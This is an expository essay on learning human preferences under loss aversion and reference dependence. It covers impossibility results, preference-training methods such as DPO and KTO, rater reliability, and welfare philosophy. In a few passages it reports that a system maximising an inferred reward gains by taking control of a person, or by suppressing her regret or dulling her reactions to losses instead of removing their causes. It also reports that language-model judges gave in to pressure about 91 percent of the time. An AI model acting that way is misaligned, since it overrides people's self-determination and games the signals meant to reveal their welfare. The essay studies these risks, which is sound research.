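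Adaptation raises a similar problem. A system that does not track the reference point will record the same person behaving differently in what looks like the same situation. Giles and Chan's results suggest that even a rough model of how behaviour changes is much better than none, although they did not study reference points.

### When biased behaviour reveals more

A bias can also make a person's behaviour more informative, provided the learner models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task, Chan and colleagues considered four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about her preferences. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if she cared a lot.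 Her behaviour removed about half of the learner's uncertainty.

Noise in people's choices helps for a related reason. Someone who always picks the better option shows which one she prefers but not by how much. If she sometimes picks the worse one, how often she does so shows how close the options are in value. In the running example, we can detect the half-point difference only because the person sometimes accepts the one-period rise.

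In the random environments, every bias Chan and colleagues tested except loss aversion was more informative than rational behaviour at some strength. Their version of loss aversion turns a positive reward r into log(1 + r) and a negative one into −c log(1 + |r|), where c sets the weight on losses. The reference point is always zero, so a loss-averse person in this model acts like a rational person with a different reward function. The result therefore doesn't show how informative loss aversion would be if the reference point moved.

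In the running example, a moving reference point can make the person's choice uninformative. If she never made mistakes and cared only about levels, she would accept a one-period change if 12 was better and refuse it if 12 was worse. With a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 2.25, she would refuse in both cases. The learner can get more information from other questions, but it has to know which ones to ask.

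### Why behaviour alone cannot give the answer

Even with better models and more data, behaviour alone does not determine a person's reward function. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) treats behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner. It proves that even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly this behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

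They also prove that the learner can do badly as a result. For any plan it might choose, there is a possible reward function under which that plan falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest shortfall any plan could have. Watching the person does not reduce this worst-case shortfall, because every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes matters worse, because the simplest explanations tend to be absurd. In one, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and she picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In another, she wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. Either explanation requires little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account is longer because it must also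 describe how she plans and where she goes wrong. Preferring simplicity also doesn't separate a sensible account from its exact opposite, in which she wants the reverse of everything and always chooses badly, because the two descriptions differ by little more than a minus sign. The argument about length is partly informal, since it depends on the language of the description and assumes that her mistakes aren't easy to deduce from her behaviour.

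In the running example, the theorem means that knowing all her choices is not enough to determine how far they reflect level utility, gains and losses, or mistakes. The four accounts below predict the same choices, but an assistant relying on them would reach different conclusions about what is good for her.

| What the learner assumes | One-period rise to 12 | Permanent rise to 12 |
|---|---|---|
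| Losses make her life worse, as her choices suggest | Decline (19.5 against 20) | Accept (26 against 20) |
| Gains and losses matter equally, and the extra weight on losses is a mistake | Accept (22 against 20) | Accept (26 against 20) |
| Only levels matter, and her concern with gains and losses is a mistake | Accept (22 against 20) | Accept (24 against 20) |
| She wants the opposite of what she chooses | Accept | Decline |

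Most people would dismiss the last account immediately because they already believe that people usually try to get what they want, a belief that her choices don't prove. The first three accounts are all reasonable, but they differ on the one-period rise.

The same trade-offs apply to the reference point. If she has lived at 10 for a long time and expects this to continue, last period's level, her average level and her expectation are all 10, so her behaviour then cannot show which of them she uses. Even when they differ, a learner can still keep any one of these rules by attributing behaviour that doesn't fit it to mistakes.

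The theorem applies to learners that assume nothing about the planner. It does not show that sensible assumptions lead to bad results, and perhaps nobody has the worst-case rewards used in the proof. The methods described earlier avoid the problem by restricting the planner. Evans and colleagues allow only a few kinds of bias, and Shah and colleagues assume that people are nearly optimal or that some of their rewards are known. These restrictions are reasonable, but the researchers chose them rather than inferring them from the data.

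### What choices reveal within Kőszegi and Rabin's model

Adopting a particular theory of reference dependence gives only limited help in inferring a reward function. In *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) analysed what choices can show if a person's reference point is the outcome she expects and every outcome is certain. They proved that choices are consistent with personal equilibrium exactly when they can be reproduced by comparing options two at a time, using a ranking that covers every pair but need not be transitive. She might rank A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C without ranking A at least as high as C. Dividing her utility into level utility and a gain–loss term places no further restriction on her choices if the analyst can freely choose which dimensions she cares about and how gains and losses count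 in each.

For example, the shopper from the section on reference points would follow through on either a plan to buy shoes or a plan not to at prices between about $62 and $162. An observer could therefore see her sometimes buy and sometimes refuse, both at $70 and at $150. She would seem indifferent between buying and not buying at each price, but given a choice between the same shoes at $70 and at $150, she always pays $70. A shopper with no reference point might show the same pattern if she found shoes and money hard to compare and ignored all but large differences.

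The learner can recover more if it assumes the simple version of the model, with constant weights on gains and losses. The level utility of the shoes is then the square root of the product of the two price limits, which is $100 for the exact limits of $61.54 and $162.50. But the learner still can't separate λ from η, the weight of the gain–loss term relative to level utility, because η = 1 and λ = 2.25 give the same limits as η = 2 and λ of about 1.94. And if the shopper always picks the better of her two possible plans, the learner cannot observe the limits.

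Gul and Pesendorfer's result is narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann's. It concerns sure outcomes and an observer who sees only choices, so it does not cover evidence from experiments that change people's expectations at random, such as the one by Campos-Mercade and colleagues.

### Observations that separate levels, losses and the reference point

In the running example, offers of different lengths can help the learner separate level utility from the effects of gains and losses, if it knows that her reference point is last period's level. Suppose it offers her a rise from 10 to 12 for n periods. The rise is worth 2n + 2 to her if she keeps it until the end of the plan, and 2n − 2.5 if she falls back to 10 afterwards. Each extra period adds 2 in both cases, which is the difference in level utility. The +2 is the value of the gain, so η is 1. The −2.5 combines the same gain with a loss of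 4.5, so λ is 2.25.

Temporary rises alone would not be enough to determine η and λ, because many combinations of the two give the same −2.5. Including rises she keeps also rules out the possibility that she simply dislikes change, because the constant for those rises would then be negative.

To find out what sets the reference point, the learner needs to see her choose between the same options at different reference points. Suppose her living standard has just fallen from 10 to 6, and she can either stay at 6 this period or take an even chance of 3 or 10. Counting only this period, and with r still at 10, staying is worth −3 and the gamble is worth −1.375, so she gambles. Once she is used to living at 6, staying is worth 6 and the gamble is worth 5.125, so she declines. A function of levels alone cannot explain both choices. The time she takes to switch shows how fast she adapts.

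Announcing some falls in advance would help to show whether past levels or expectations set her reference point. If expectations do, she should decline the gamble from the start, provided she has known about the fall for long enough. If past levels do, the announcement should make no difference.

These calculations assume that the learner can repeat an offer often enough to average out her mistakes, and that she believes what it tells her about how long a rise will last. Real offers of a lasting rise in living standard are rare. Repeated offers can also change what she expects, and so shift the reference point that the learner is trying to measure. The learner would probably have to combine data from many people, but λ varies widely between them.

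Even ideal data of this kind would show only how her choices respond to levels, gains and losses, not which of these responses are mistakes. To identify the mistakes, the learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which lets it choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour. In their example, a contestant in a spelling contest gets a word wrong, curses and blushes. A learner could assume that signs of shame or regret reveal what the contestant was trying to achieve. Without that assumption, they are just more behaviour to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a few such assumptions to tell the learner a lot, because people largely agree about which behaviour is irrational. But they warn against making regret itself the target, since a system could then suppress expressions of regret instead of preventing its causes.

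In the running example, the system could ask her about one-period rises she had accepted. If she usually said afterwards that they had been worth it, that would suggest she overestimates how much it hurts to go back. If she wished she had refused, that would suggest her refusals reflect something she cares about. Either conclusion depends on what she says later being a better guide than what she chose. Using known rewards, as Shah and colleagues do, doesn't avoid this problem, because a player may still mind losing points in a game even after an experimenter announces that only the final score counts.

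The assumption also affects how much freedom a system leaves her. If the system treats her loss aversion as a mistake, it can score higher by accepting the one-period rise against her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system which aims only to maximise a person's inferred reward gains by taking control whenever that person is not perfectly rational. They note that their framework does not yet include a notion of self-determination that would count against taking control.

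## Reference points in human ratings of AI outputs

When a person tells a system which of two answers she prefers, her judgement may depend on a reference point, such as the other answer on the screen, the quality she expected or the best answer she can imagine. This can happen even though ratings seem easier to interpret than behaviour, from which the system has to infer what she was trying to achieve. Some training methods for language models now include a comparison with a reference point.

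### How expectations can change a rating

Expectations affect ratings most when a rater sees one answer at a time. If she is used to excellent answers, she may reject one that would have pleased her a year ago. Comparing two answers reduces this effect, because she judges both against the same expectation. If they differ only in overall quality, she prefers the better one whatever she expected.

This protection can fail when the answers differ in more than one way. Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for friendliness, while answer B scores 6 and 7. A rater adds up each answer's scores, then compares each feature with what she is used to, adding any gain and subtracting 2.25 times any loss, as in the running example. If she is used to answers like A, she values A at 12 and B at 13 + 3 − 2.25 × 2 = 11.5, so she prefers A. If she is used to answers like B, she values B at 13 and A at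 12 + 2 − 2.25 × 3 = 7.25, so she prefers B. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it would treat a disagreement between a rater used to A and one used to B as noise.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It gives each answer a score s, the logarithm of

probability of the answer under the model in training ÷ its probability under the starting model.

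Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to widen the gap between the scores of the preferred answer and the rejected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that DPO has the same general form as a prospect-theory valuation, with the rejected answer's score as the reference point. However, the score measures how much training has changed the model's probability of giving an answer, not how much the rater liked it.

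### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh and colleagues' own method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. It replaces the rejected answer with a more general reference point, z₀, on the assumption that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written. The value of an answer is

- λ_D σ(β(s − z₀)) if the rater approved it,
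- λ_U σ(β(z₀ − s)) if she rejected it.

Here λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable answers, and β controls how quickly the logistic curve σ flattens. Training reduces the loss, which is the answer's weight minus its value, so it pushes the scores of approved answers above z₀ and those of rejected answers below it. The logistic curve keeps prospect theory's diminishing sensitivity in both directions but has no kink at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose it because prospect theory's original curve made training numerically unstable.

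The reference point z₀ is the average score of the answers that the model in training would write. This average, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, starts at zero and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Suppose an approved answer has become 20 times as likely as before, so that s is about 3. With z₀ = 1, β = 0.1 and both weights at 1, its value is σ(0.2), or about 0.55. If the model has moved far enough for z₀ to be 3 as well, the value is 0.5. Making all the answers the model usually gives more likely therefore achieves little, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the approved ones.

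KTO uses a rough estimate of z₀ because generating new answers at every training step to calculate it would be slow. It takes a small batch of examples, pairs each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, and averages the scores of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, it uses zero. KTO applies the same estimate to every example in the batch and treats it as fixed for that step.

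Despite the method's name, its default settings include no loss aversion, because both weights are 1. When the numbers of approved and rejected answers differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the approved ones between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the rejected ones. With one approved answer for every ten rejected, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. They suggest that tasks such as preventing toxic output may need more weight on rejected answers. An answer gets its weight from the rater's label, so an approved answer keeps the weight λ_D even when its score is below z₀. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts this loss to control tasks in which people label stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe. It also sets the weights according to the number of examples of each kind.

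In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even though Ethayarajh and colleagues had split the preference pairs into separate approvals and rejections for KTO. GPT-4 judged most of these comparisons, but people also compared each model's answers with those in the original dataset. They preferred the KTO model's answer in 72.9 percent of 214 comparisons and the DPO model's in 62.1 percent of another 214. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90 percent of the approved answers.

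They also changed parts of the formula to see which mattered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with rejected answers weighted twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
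| KTO with approved answers weighted twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO with a straight line instead of the logistic curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The reference point and the flattening curve both improve results, but a weight on losses close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 makes them worse. These tests measure correct answers, so the worse results are not evidence against loss aversion in raters. The curve's success also doesn't show that it describes human judgement. Ethayarajh and colleagues give a more technical explanation: the curve's flat ends make training ignore examples far from z₀, many of which may be mislabelled.

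They also prove that, with equal weights, KTO favours the majority when raters contradict each other. If most raters are used to accurate but brusque answers like A, training moves the model towards A, and raters used to friendlier answers get answers they like less.

### Whose gains and losses KTO measures

KTO's reference point, z₀, depends only on two versions of a language model and a batch of text, so it doesn't reflect anything about the rater's life. Suppose two people with a living standard of 6 approve the same financial advice. Last year, the first was at 10 and the second was at 3. Their approvals have the same effect on training, so KTO cannot learn from them that the first person has suffered a loss and the second has made a gain.

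z₀ is doubtful even as an account of what raters expect from a chatbot. It measures how far the model has moved, so it would also rise if the answers got worse, whereas a rater's expectations would presumably fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly value text differently from gambles over money, and leave open which reference point would describe readers best.

### Adding distorted probabilities

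KTO leaves out the other half of prospect theory, its account of how people misjudge probabilities. People tend to give extreme outcomes too much weight and ordinary ones too little. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add this bias in *Humanline*. In their illustration, a 20 percent chance of winning $100 feels like 30 percent, while a 60 percent chance of winning $50 feels like 50 percent. They argue that training should use a model's possible answers in proportion to how likely they seem to people, rather than their actual probabilities.

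This leads to two changes that can be added to DPO, KTO and similar methods. The first regularly replaces the comparison model, which stays fixed in standard DPO and KTO, with a recent copy of the model being trained. The second limits how much of the change in any single token's probability counts (a token is a word or part of a word). In most of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the counted ratio of new to old probability was kept between 0.22 and 4.48. They prove that a similar limit in established reinforcement-learning methods is a special case of sampling according to distorted probabilities.

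With the changes, training takes much less computation. Online methods, which keep generating new answers as the model learns, usually work better than offline methods, which reuse a fixed set. On a test of following instructions, online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. With the two changes, offline training matched online training, and for one method it was more than six times faster. On mathematics problems, a model that generated new answers 64 times less often during training and one trained fully online both solved about 59 percent.

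Most of the gain on the instruction test came from updating the comparison model, which has little to do with misjudged probabilities, although closing the gap also required the limit. Liu and colleagues did not measure how likely the answers seemed to readers, and assume that people distort probabilities in the same way for text as for money. A reward model labelled the training answers for the instruction test and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so these findings are evidence that the training is efficient, but not of how people perceive text.

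### Judging behaviour against the best available

Researchers usually assume that people comparing two short clips of a robot or a game character prefer the one with more total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

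In their main illustration, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. Another was about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first has more total reward because it has not yet suffered any damage, but most people would surely prefer the second driver's behaviour. If nothing depends on chance, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)),

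where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a given position. Suppose a character loses one point per step and is five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal give a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away give −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split between them, while the regret model predicts that 98 percent of people choose the first. If chance is involved, regret depends on the quality of each decision and not on luck, so someone who wins with an overpriced lottery ticket still made a bad choice.

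Knox and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. They taught participants the rewards and then asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. On judgements held back for testing, the regret model gave people's answers a typical probability of about 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for the total-reward model and 50 percent for chance. When there was little data, reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the total-reward model. Both models did well with plenty of data.

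The improvement in prediction is small, and it doesn't show that people compare what they see with the best alternative. When outcomes don't depend on chance, low regret means that the reward plus the improvement in the van's prospects is high. Participants who noticed whether the van's situation was getting better or worse would therefore have given the same answers as participants who made that comparison.

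The regret model also has a theoretical advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited data would be enough to identify the best plans. This is not guaranteed if people judge by total reward. If each step in the earlier example earned one point instead of losing one, the character should avoid the goal forever, yet people comparing equally long clips by total reward would make the same choices as before. The proof assumes a model of the rater, so it does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. It also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is hard outside their own expertise.

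Since the reference point is the best possible outcome, every clip either matches it or counts as a loss. There are no gains to weigh against losses, so the model cannot represent loss aversion. It learns an ordinary reward function. In the model, the comparison affects how a person rates behaviour but is not part of what she wants.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to text in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that a reader judges unfinished reasoning by where it seems to be heading and what the writer could have done instead. Their score for a reasoning step combines the term used in DPO with one that compares how the rest of the answer went with how the best model would have continued.

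Kim and colleagues' method clearly beat DPO in their main tests, but its results against KTO were mixed. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it won 36.6 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, against 34.7 percent for KTO and 23.9 percent for DPO. On Arena-Hard, KTO led by 30.4 to 27.1. Kim and colleagues also cut the endings off correct mathematical solutions and added the shortened versions to the training data, marked as worse than the full ones. DPO's score on GSM8K rose by about 5 points, while their method's score hardly changed, which suggests that their method already favoured complete solutions. The work extends the regret model without testing it on people, because the preference data were generated synthetically or from whether the final answer was right, and other language models judged the tests of helpfulness.

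### Whether ratings reflect stable preferences

All these methods assume that the rater has a preference to report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well people keep track of their own ratings. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person praised a rejected answer shown as their choice for being specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

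Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. The 91 percent figure is less direct evidence for this than it appears. The swap came after the choice, so it left the original rating intact, and nobody repeated the comparisons to see whether people would choose differently. Many participants may have forgotten the two unfamiliar texts or trusted what the page showed. Some who reported nothing wrong still gave explanations that matched their original choice. The result does show that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of why she chose an answer, which matters for any system that uses such explanations to tell mistakes from preferences.

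A separate experiment showed that unreliable ratings could easily go unnoticed. Wu trained two reward models after randomly reversing some of the ratings in their training data. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when about 16 percent of ratings were reversed for one model and 33 percent for the other. The usual accuracy measure was much less sensitive, falling by less than one percentage point when 10 percent were reversed. Reversals did far more damage when they affected close comparisons, where real raters are probably least reliable. Wu recommends asking raters how confident they are and checking whether their answers are consistent.

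Using language models as judges doesn't solve the problem. When Wu calmly but falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer, nine nearly always corrected the error. But when Wu described their choice correctly and pressured them to change it, the typical model gave in about 91 percent of the time.

### Asking how much better an answer is

Even stable comparisons leave out how much a difference matters. A rater may prefer one answer because it corrects a dangerous medical error and another because it fixes a spelling mistake, but each counts as one win. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer, but nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the two preferences would look similarly strong. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method that uses only such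 comparisons can always find the model people would like best.

Their alternative is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. A reward model then learns scores whose differences match these amounts. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgements, each taking only about 6 to 10 percent longer than an ordinary comparison. On new examples, a model trained on the amounts predicted raters' amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained only on comparisons. The comparison-only model was at a disadvantage because it had never seen an amount, but the result still shows that the raters' figures were not just noise. Training on the amounts also improved scores on tests such as Arena-Hard.

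The raters did not actually pay, and the question puts them in the position of the buyers in the mug experiment. Asking how much they would have to be paid to give up the better answer might produce much higher amounts, as it did among the sellers.

In the running example, these amounts do not determine the difference in level utility. Suppose the person values money in the same units as her living standard and feels no extra gain or loss from the payment itself. She would pay 4 for a rise from 10 to 12, because the level and the gain are worth 2 each. To accept a fall from 12 to 10, she would need 2 + 2.25 × 2 = 6.5. Neither amount equals the difference in level utility, which is only 2, and together they give only two equations for three unknowns (the level difference, η and λ). The system also needs information about how she compares 10 and 12 once she is used to each.

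### From better answers to the person who rates them

Asking raters for amounts captures the strength of their preferences, which comparisons miss. The regret model is slightly better than total reward at describing how people judge behaviour, at least in one game. There is evidence that people like the answers from models trained with KTO, but not that KTO's formula describes how people value those answers. For Humanline and the 2026 version of the regret model, the evidence so far shows only that they train language models well on the data they are given.

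None of these methods records the rater's own reference point. To test whether it affects her ratings, researchers could randomly assign people to see either good or poor answers before they all rate the same answer. If approval rates differed between the groups, researchers could include the earlier answers in the reward model's input and correct for their effect. Her ratings of a chatbot's advice about a fall from 10 to 6 mostly concern the advice. To learn what counts as a loss in her life, researchers would need evidence about changes in her own circumstances, such as her responses to the offers described in the previous section.

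## Whether gains and losses count towards welfare

Researchers might know the reference point of the person in the running example, and exactly how much weight she gives to losses, and still have to decide whether a loss makes her life worse. Three claims about her are easy to confuse:

- She chooses as if a loss weighs more than an equal gain.
- A loss feels worse to her than an equal gain feels good.
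- A loss is worse for her than an equal gain is good for her.

The experiments with mugs and gambles support the claim about choice, but they did not measure how anyone felt, and no experiment alone can establish what is good for a person. People can also choose something other than what would feel best to them. Suppose someone turns down a rise from 10 to 12 that would last one period, but losses feel only 1.5 times as strong as gains. The first period would have felt like 14 (12 plus the gain of 2), and the second like 7 (10 minus 1.5 times the loss of 2). That totals 21, against 20 for staying at 10, so she has refused something she would have enjoyed on balance.

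### What people choose and what they feel

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, distinguish an outcome's decision utility, which is its weight in a person's choices, from its experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

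People with normal memories make related errors. In a Toronto hospital, patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy. Their overall ratings afterwards correlated with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments (0.67), but hardly at all with the length of the procedure (0.03). In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of them. This was mildly uncomfortable, but these patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the others did.

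Memory is therefore an unreliable check on loss aversion. A system could ask the person in the running example whether a one-period rise had been worth it, but the worst moment comes at the end, so she may remember the episode as worse than it was.

In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), Kermer and colleagues asked people to predict how they would feel about winning and losing money in a gambling task. People expected losses to affect them more than equal gains, but when they gambled, the losses hurt less than they had predicted. The paper concludes that losses have a greater emotional impact than equal gains only in people's forecasts. If this were true in general, people would choose as if losses mattered more than equal gains, even though losses do not affect their feelings more. But small sums in a laboratory are weak evidence about losing a job or a home.

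Even perfect measurements of feeling would not settle what is good for someone. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin limit their theory to cases where a separate value judgement has made experience a relevant criterion, and accept that this excludes some human outcomes.

### The case for treating loss aversion as a mistake

Critics of loss aversion argue that the wording of a question often affects whether a person sees an outcome as a gain or a loss, but cannot affect her welfare. The best-known evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), which asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose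 the first programme. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme, although the programmes were the same.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) uses this result to illustrate loss aversion, but prospect theory explains it without any extra weight on losses. With α at 0.88, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 and the gamble about 93. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the certain option is worth about −195λ and the gamble about −186λ. The weight on losses, λ, multiplies both values, so it doesn't affect the choice. The reversal comes from diminishing sensitivity and from a change in the reference point, which is 600 deaths in the first wording and none in the second.

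The experiment is good evidence that wording alone can move a reference point and lead people to make contradictory choices, but it does not show that every reference point is arbitrary. A person whose living standard has fallen from 10 to 6 has lost something, however anyone describes the change. Wording can also change how an outcome feels. Bostrom and Ord report that credit card companies lobbied to have shops advertise a discount for cash instead of a surcharge for cards. If customers resent a surcharge more than a missed discount, the wording affects their experience as well as their choices.

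Another argument concerns mistaken forecasts. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, propose that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. For example, a hungry shopper buys too much food for next week. In their simplest formula, a person's prediction lies between how she will value an outcome at the time and how she would value it if her present state persisted.

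In the running example, this means she underestimates how far her reference point will move. A fall from 10 to 8 for five periods gives her 3.5 in the first period and 8 in each of the other four, or 35.5 in total. That is 14.5 less than she would get by staying at 10. But if she predicts 5.75 for each later period, halfway between 3.5 and 8, she expects a total of only 26.5, which is 23.5 less than staying at 10. She would then turn down compensation worth 20, although accepting it would leave her 5.5 better off.

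This is a strong reason to correct her estimate of how long the loss will hurt, but a weak reason to ignore the loss, because an accurate forecast would still include the loss she feels before she adapts. That felt loss accounts for 4.5 of the 14.5 points, and the lower living standard accounts for the other 10.

A third argument starts from people's attachment to what they already have. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The survey asked them to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose what they had, and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 percent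 preferred to keep it, and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable option. Some of this difference might have causes other than bias, since people used to power cuts may have found ways to cope with them.

Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect status quo bias. When someone opposes a change in one direction, they consider whether she would also oppose a change in the opposite direction. If she opposes both, she must think that the present level is better than anything nearby, which would be a surprising coincidence. Unless she can explain why the present level is best, there is reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord mainly apply the test to opposition to raising human intelligence, because most people who oppose raising it would presumably also oppose lowering it.

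The person in the running example prefers a permanently higher living standard to a permanently lower one, but she refuses one-period changes in either direction. She can explain these refusals by saying that every one-period change involves a loss that hurts. That explanation is good enough only if her losses count towards her welfare, which is in dispute.

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, lists considerations that people offer in favour of the status quo. One is the cost of switching, which is a good reason not to change, as when a country keeps its old units of measurement because replacing them would be expensive. Another is loss aversion, which critics of status quo bias do not accept as a good reason. The pain of a loss could be classed under either consideration.

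Bostrom and Ord partly concede this. They accept that people may become attached to a mug they have just received, that this need not be irrational, and that an ethical evaluation of a change has to include people's emotional reactions to it. They are concerned about people who mistake their own attachment for a reason when judging what is good for society. The reversal test is therefore better suited to exposing an adviser's bias than to showing that a client's feelings don't matter.

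### The case for counting losses

The simplest reason to count losses is that people feel them. If welfare depends even partly on experience, then a period that feels like −3 is worse than one that feels like 6, whatever caused the difference. This reason justifies counting only the losses a person feels, and only as strongly as she feels them, so a λ estimated from choices may be too high. A measure of how a period feels already includes the pain of the loss, so subtracting a gain–loss term as well would count the loss twice.

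Relying on feelings has the same problem as relying on regret, because a machine could improve its score by hiding a loss or dulling the person's reaction to it. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must believe that something besides feeling matters.

Nebel defends some preferences for the status quo without relying on feelings. He begins with subjective theories, according to which a person's reasons depend on her own preferences. A subjective theorist can criticise a preference that rests on ignorance, but people favour the status quo even in experiments where they have the same relevant information about both options. Nebel points out that insisting an ideally rational person would ignore which option is the status quo merely assumes that such preferences are irrational. A value-learning system that corrects people's preferences only for missing information would therefore often leave their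 preference for the status quo in place.

Nebel then considers theories on which some things are worth preferring whatever a person happens to want. On one of these, conservatism about value, people have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even if something slightly better could replace them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that it would be wrong to destroy a valuable thing casually for the sake of a somewhat more valuable one. Most people would not swap an old friend for a new one who was slightly better company. On this view, the reason to keep a particular thing is its value, not its being the status quo, although this reason applies only to things that already exist.

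Nebel opens with Coca-Cola's 1985 decision to replace its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers objected because they did not want to lose the old drink, not because they disliked the new taste. The company had missed this because it measured only taste.

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that the theory merely turns a known bias into a principle. If people are irrationally attached to the status quo, the fact that conservatism seems right to them is poor evidence that it is right. This objection weakens the appeal to intuition but does not show that attachment to an old friend has the same cause as attachment to a mug or an investment.

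Even if conservatism is true, it does little to justify loss aversion about money. It supports preserving particular things, such as a painting, a house or a friendship. A living standard of 10 is not such a thing, and one dollar is as good as another. Conservatism might explain why a person should keep her family home, but not why losing $1,000 should count for more than gaining $1,000.

The philosopher Joshua Glasgow gives a more general defence in *The Shape of a Life and the Value of Loss and Gain* (2013). Glasgow starts from the common belief that a life that improves is better than one that declines, if everything else is equal. Suppose one life has three periods at levels of 4, 8 and 12, and another has the same levels in reverse. Both add up to 24, but most people would prefer the first. Glasgow argues that this is because a loss in how well someone's life is going is bad in itself,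 and a gain is good in itself. If gains and losses have equal weight, the first life is worth 24 + 8 = 32 and the second 24 − 8 = 16.

The gain–loss term in the running example has this form, because the reference point is last period's level. But Glasgow's argument applies even if the person neither notices nor minds the change, and it does not show that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains.

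The claim conflicts with the theory of total utility in *Back to Bentham*, which adds up how each moment feels and gives every moment the same weight. The theory assumes separability, which means that the value of a moment does not depend on what came before or after it. If the three numbers already include any pleasure in rising and any pain in falling, the two lives are equally good on this theory. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with separability and equal weighting, so the theory does not by itself refute Glasgow.

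The same belief has other explanations, which do not require gains and losses to matter in themselves. People may be imagining the hope in one life and the disappointment in the other. The philosopher David Velleman emphasises the story that connects the periods of a life, for instance when someone succeeds because of what she learned from an earlier failure. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to imagine a life whose ups and downs are neither felt nor connected by a story, and intuitions about such a strange case are less clear.

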